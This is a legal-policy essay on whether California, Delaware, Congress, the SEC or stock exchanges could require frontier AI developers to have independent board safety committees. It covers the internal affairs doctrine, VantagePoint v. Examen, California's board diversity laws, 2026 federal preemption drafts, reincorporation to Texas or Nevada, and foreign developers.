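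The law firm Simpson Thacher lists the matters that section 2115 puts under California law, including the annual election of directors, their standard of care and limits on mergers. The section exempts companies listed on the main exchanges, so it can cover OpenAI but not Anthropic, the reverse of the audit committee rule. A private developer might still fall outside it. A San Francisco company with 70 percent of its payroll, 20 percent of its property and 15 percent of its sales in California would average only 35 percent.

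In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply California's section 2115. Examen, a Delaware corporation, had agreed to merge with the publisher Reed Elsevier. The venture capital firm VantagePoint, which owned about 83 percent of Examen's preferred shares, opposed the merger. Under Delaware law all the shares voted together, and Examen told the Delaware Court of Chancery (2005) that 5,148,805 votes would be enough to approve the deal. Under California law the preferred shares would also have voted separately, so VantagePoint could have blocked it.

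In *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (Holland, 2005), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the Court of Chancery's judgment for Examen. The court treated the internal affairs doctrine as a constitutional requirement as well as a rule for choosing between two states' laws. It reasoned that directors have a right under the Due Process Clause to know which law governs their actions, and that under the Commerce Clause a state has no interest in the internal affairs of another state's corporations.

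California courts don't have to accept Delaware's reading of the federal Constitution. In 1982 a California appeals court upheld section 2115 and required a Utah corporation to use cumulative voting, which helps minority shareholders elect a director. A commentator on JD Supra doubts that California's courts would follow *VantagePoint*. Kirkland & Ellis' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) concluded that *VantagePoint* had not completely settled whether section 2115 applies to private companies from other states.

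The result may depend on which court rules first. Examen sued in Delaware on 3 March 2005, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later. A developer resisting a California board mandate would probably sue quickly in Delaware too. Judges would have little other precedent, since the H2O casebook entry *Vantagepoint v. Examen Inc* describes section 2115 as the only sustained challenge to the internal affairs doctrine in the United States.

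### California's board diversity laws

California later tried to regulate the boards of listed companies. SB 826, which became law in 2018, applied to companies with shares on a major American exchange and their principal executive offices in California, expressly including those incorporated elsewhere. Each company needed at least one woman on its board by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021, a company with five directors needed at least two women, and one with six or more needed at least three. The fine was $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one. AB 979, passed in 2020, added similar requirements for directors who were from underrepresented racial or ethnic groups or who identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender.

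Governor Jerry Brown conceded when he signed California's SB 826 that its legal flaws might prove fatal. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, argued that under the internal affairs doctrine the law could bind only companies both incorporated and based in California.

Courts struck down both laws on other grounds. In April 2022, a Los Angeles Superior Court judge held that AB 979 violated the equal protection guarantee in California's constitution. Another judge of that court held the same of SB 826 in May, after a trial. In 2023, a federal judge in Sacramento also ruled against AB 979, under the federal Equal Protection Clause and a civil rights statute. These rulings did not settle whether California can regulate the board of a Delaware corporation.

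A safety committee rule would require directors to be independent and have relevant expertise, so the equal protection rulings would not block it. A developer challenging the rule would have to rely on the internal affairs doctrine instead. But many companies might comply without suing. Most of the companies covered by SB 826 that had all-male boards appointed women before the courts ruled, although the state never fined anyone. Appointing one director is a small burden, however, and a developer would have much more reason to sue over a committee that could stop a release.

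### A safety committee as a condition of release

A state might avoid the doctrine by regulating the release of models instead of company structure. Suppose California prohibited any developer from offering a frontier model in the state unless a committee of independent directors had approved it. The rule would apply to a Texas or Delaware corporation only if it wanted to offer a frontier model in California.

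The argument for such a rule is that releasing a dangerous model affects the public, while the internal affairs doctrine concerns relations inside the company. Delaware's own courts accept that other states' laws can govern a company's contracts and the injuries it causes. The Supreme Court gives states wide control over what businesses sell within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. California already applies its audit committee rule to large charities that operate in the state but are incorporated elsewhere.

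A California appeals court provided some support in 2012. Alexander Lidow, chief executive of a Delaware corporation based in California, said the company had forced him out for raising concerns about possible wrongdoing. Removing a chief executive is normally an internal affair, but the court applied California law because such retaliation affected the wider public.

The opposing argument is that the release may be conduct, but the committee is part of the company's structure. The rule would determine who could sit on the committee and whether the full board could overrule it, which are relations among directors. If attaching a board rule to a sale were enough to avoid the internal affairs doctrine, California could require worker directors at every company that sold cars there, and the state of incorporation would have little authority left.

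The pork case also differs because a farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens and send only those to California. A developer has only one board, so if California and New York required different committees, it might be unable to satisfy both. In *CTS*, the Court relied on the need to avoid that kind of conflict.

A rule that specified the members and powers of a board committee would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge, even if the state called it a rule about releases. A rule that required an independent review but let the developer choose the reviewer would be easier to defend. Similarly, federal rules require an institutional review board to approve a study before researchers test a new drug on people. The review board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, but it doesn't have to be part of the institution's board of directors.

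Under such a law, OpenAI could use its existing safety committee, and another developer could hire outside reviewers. But outside reviewers would have no say over the company's budget or its choice of executives. A rule about releases would also not cover models that a developer used only internally, unless the state extended it to training or internal use within its borders.

### What Congress and the SEC can require

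Congress doesn't face the same difficulty, because the Supreme Court lets it regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, whoever owns the business. Frontier developers buy chips from abroad, rent data centers in several states and sell to customers across the country. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

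Federal law already regulates some private companies' boards. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, prohibits one person from serving as a director of two competing corporations above a certain size, whether or not either has public shareholders. Congress limited the Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee rule to listed issuers, which suited the aim of protecting investors, but it could have covered private companies too. Congress can't order Delaware to amend its corporate law, because the Constitution does not let it command state legislatures, so it would have to impose the duty on developers directly.

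The SEC has much less freedom. In 1988 it adopted a rule barring exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting power of their existing shareholders, for example by issuing new shares with ten votes each. A federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990). The court held that the Exchange Act let the agency require disclosure and fair voting procedures, but not decide how much power each class of shareholders should have. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the SEC could create a federal corporate law by controlling access to the exchanges.

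Congress gave the SEC express power over audit committees in 2002. It has given the SEC no such power over safety committees, so the agency probably couldn't require them, even at Alphabet or Anthropic. The SEC could more easily make listed companies disclose whether they have a safety committee.

The exchanges might act on their own, but the SEC must approve their rules. Nasdaq adopted a rule in 2021 that required most listed companies to have diverse directors or explain why they did not. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned the SEC's approval by nine votes to eight, finding that the rule had too little to do with the purposes of the Exchange Act. A rule requiring a safety committee would face the same objection, although Nasdaq could argue that an AI disaster would also hurt shareholders.

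### Federal override of state AI law

Congress can also preempt, or displace, state laws. As of early December 2026, it had not passed a statute broadly preempting state AI laws, but it was considering several proposals.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and an executive order is not a statute. But the threat of litigation can still influence legislators. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued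 but before any court ruled. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

If California required safety committees at Delaware corporations, the task force could use the arguments from *VantagePoint* to challenge the requirement. If Delaware imposed the same requirement on its own corporations, *CTS* would be a serious obstacle to a challenge.

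#### The Great American AI Act

The June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would go furthest. For three years after enactment, it would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development to include "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model meets the safety thresholds for release. That is the main task of a safety committee, so the draft would probably displace a state law that required one.

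The draft preserves laws on the "deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI products, and a state could argue that its rule qualifies because it only limits which models a developer may offer. The developer would have the better argument, because the committee would make its decision before deployment. The draft also preserves laws of general applicability, so a state could require every large corporation, including AI developers, to have a risk committee.

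Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors expected the draft to "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. His objection applies especially to board mandates, because the draft would prevent states from requiring safety committees and would not create a federal requirement instead.

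#### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Board composition is not among them. The auditing provision covers assessment by "a person other than its developer", and a committee of the company's own directors would ordinarily count as part of the developer. The bill would therefore probably not block a state rule on board safety committees.

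If the state rule made the committee publish its findings or hire outside testers, the bill could displace those requirements. A state would also take a risk by putting the committee in a parent foundation, as at OpenAI, because a court might treat the foundation as a separate legal person from the developer.

The word "new" is also unclear, because the bill doesn't specify whether it spares duties that states had already imposed. On 19 November, Representative Trahan published a plan that would resolve some of these questions through what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. A state board mandate should count as more protective, although someone would have to decide how to compare a board committee with a federal audit.

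#### The Senate draft

Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. The text is unpublished, so it is impossible to tell whether a state rule on boards would survive. If the draft overrode every state duty meant to prevent catastrophic risks, it would probably override a rule requiring a safety committee.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it displace a state safety committee rule? |
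|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | No, but the Justice Department could sue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Not passed | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's changes | Proposed in November | Probably not |
| Senate draft | No published text | Unclear |

None of these bills seemed close to passing. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, no AI bill approved by a House committee that summer had reached the House floor. Senator Cruz told Everett and Gold that his committee could vote on the Senate bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

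In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. That makes floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, more likely than the June draft's approach, though President Trump could veto either.

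### Moving to Nevada or Texas

A company can change the law that governs its board by reincorporating elsewhere, without moving any staff or computers. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Tesla followed in June. Both moves came after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla.

Leaving Delaware has become easier. Until 2022, a Delaware corporation needed every shareholder's consent to convert directly into another state's corporation. It now generally needs only a majority of the votes. In a 2025 case about TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should normally defer to directors who decide to reincorporate in another state. If Delaware passed a board mandate that took effect in a year, a developer whose founders controlled the vote could leave before the deadline.

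Delaware's legislature also has a financial reason not to regulate AI developers' boards. About a fifth of the state's general revenue comes from the annual tax that companies pay to be incorporated there. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left or threatened to leave, the legislature tried to keep companies by making it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners. It would be unlikely to then pass a law that might lead AI developers to leave.

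A developer that moved might also face weaker oversight in general. Nevada makes directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, which is a harder standard for shareholders to meet than Delaware's duty of oversight. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the shares, or $60 billion of stock at a company worth $2 trillion, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

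Reincorporating would not free a developer from a federal mandate or a valid state rule about releases. A mandate based on headquarters, like SB 826, would be harder to avoid than one based on incorporation, because the company would have to move its executives. But Tesla and SpaceX have also moved their headquarters from California to Texas.

### Foreign developers with American customers

Congress can regulate a foreign developer's sales in the United States even if the developer has no American directors, no American subsidiary and no shares listed on an American exchange. It could allow those sales only if the developer has a safety committee.

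The statute would have to say explicitly that it applies abroad, because American courts presume that a federal law doesn't unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this rule to securities fraud in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Requiring a company in Paris or Hangzhou to have a board committee might fail that test, but a condition on sales to Americans regulates conduct inside the United States.

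Courts also need authority over the company itself. A state court generally has that authority only if the developer has directed its business at that state. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court gave Congress more room to bring foreign defendants into federal courts. A statute could simplify this by requiring each foreign developer to appoint an American agent who can receive orders and answer for the company. The EU's AI Act already requires many foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe.

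Congress shouldn't require an American type of board. Mistral's legal form requires a president but no board of directors, and large German companies have two boards. Accepting an equivalent body would also reduce the chance that a developer would have to break its home country's law to comply with the American law.

When a developer ignores the law, Congress can act against the American companies that distribute its products. A 2024 statute prohibited app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025. An AI law could similarly prohibit American cloud companies from hosting a model whose developer had no approved committee.

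It would be harder to find out whether a foreign committee was really independent. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official permission. Regulators met a similar obstacle under Sarbanes-Oxley, when China refused for years to let the American audit regulator inspect the accounting firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to stop trading in those companies' shares, and in 2022 China allowed full inspections. A Chinese AI developer with few paying customers in the United States would have much less to lose than those companies, which risked losing their American investors.
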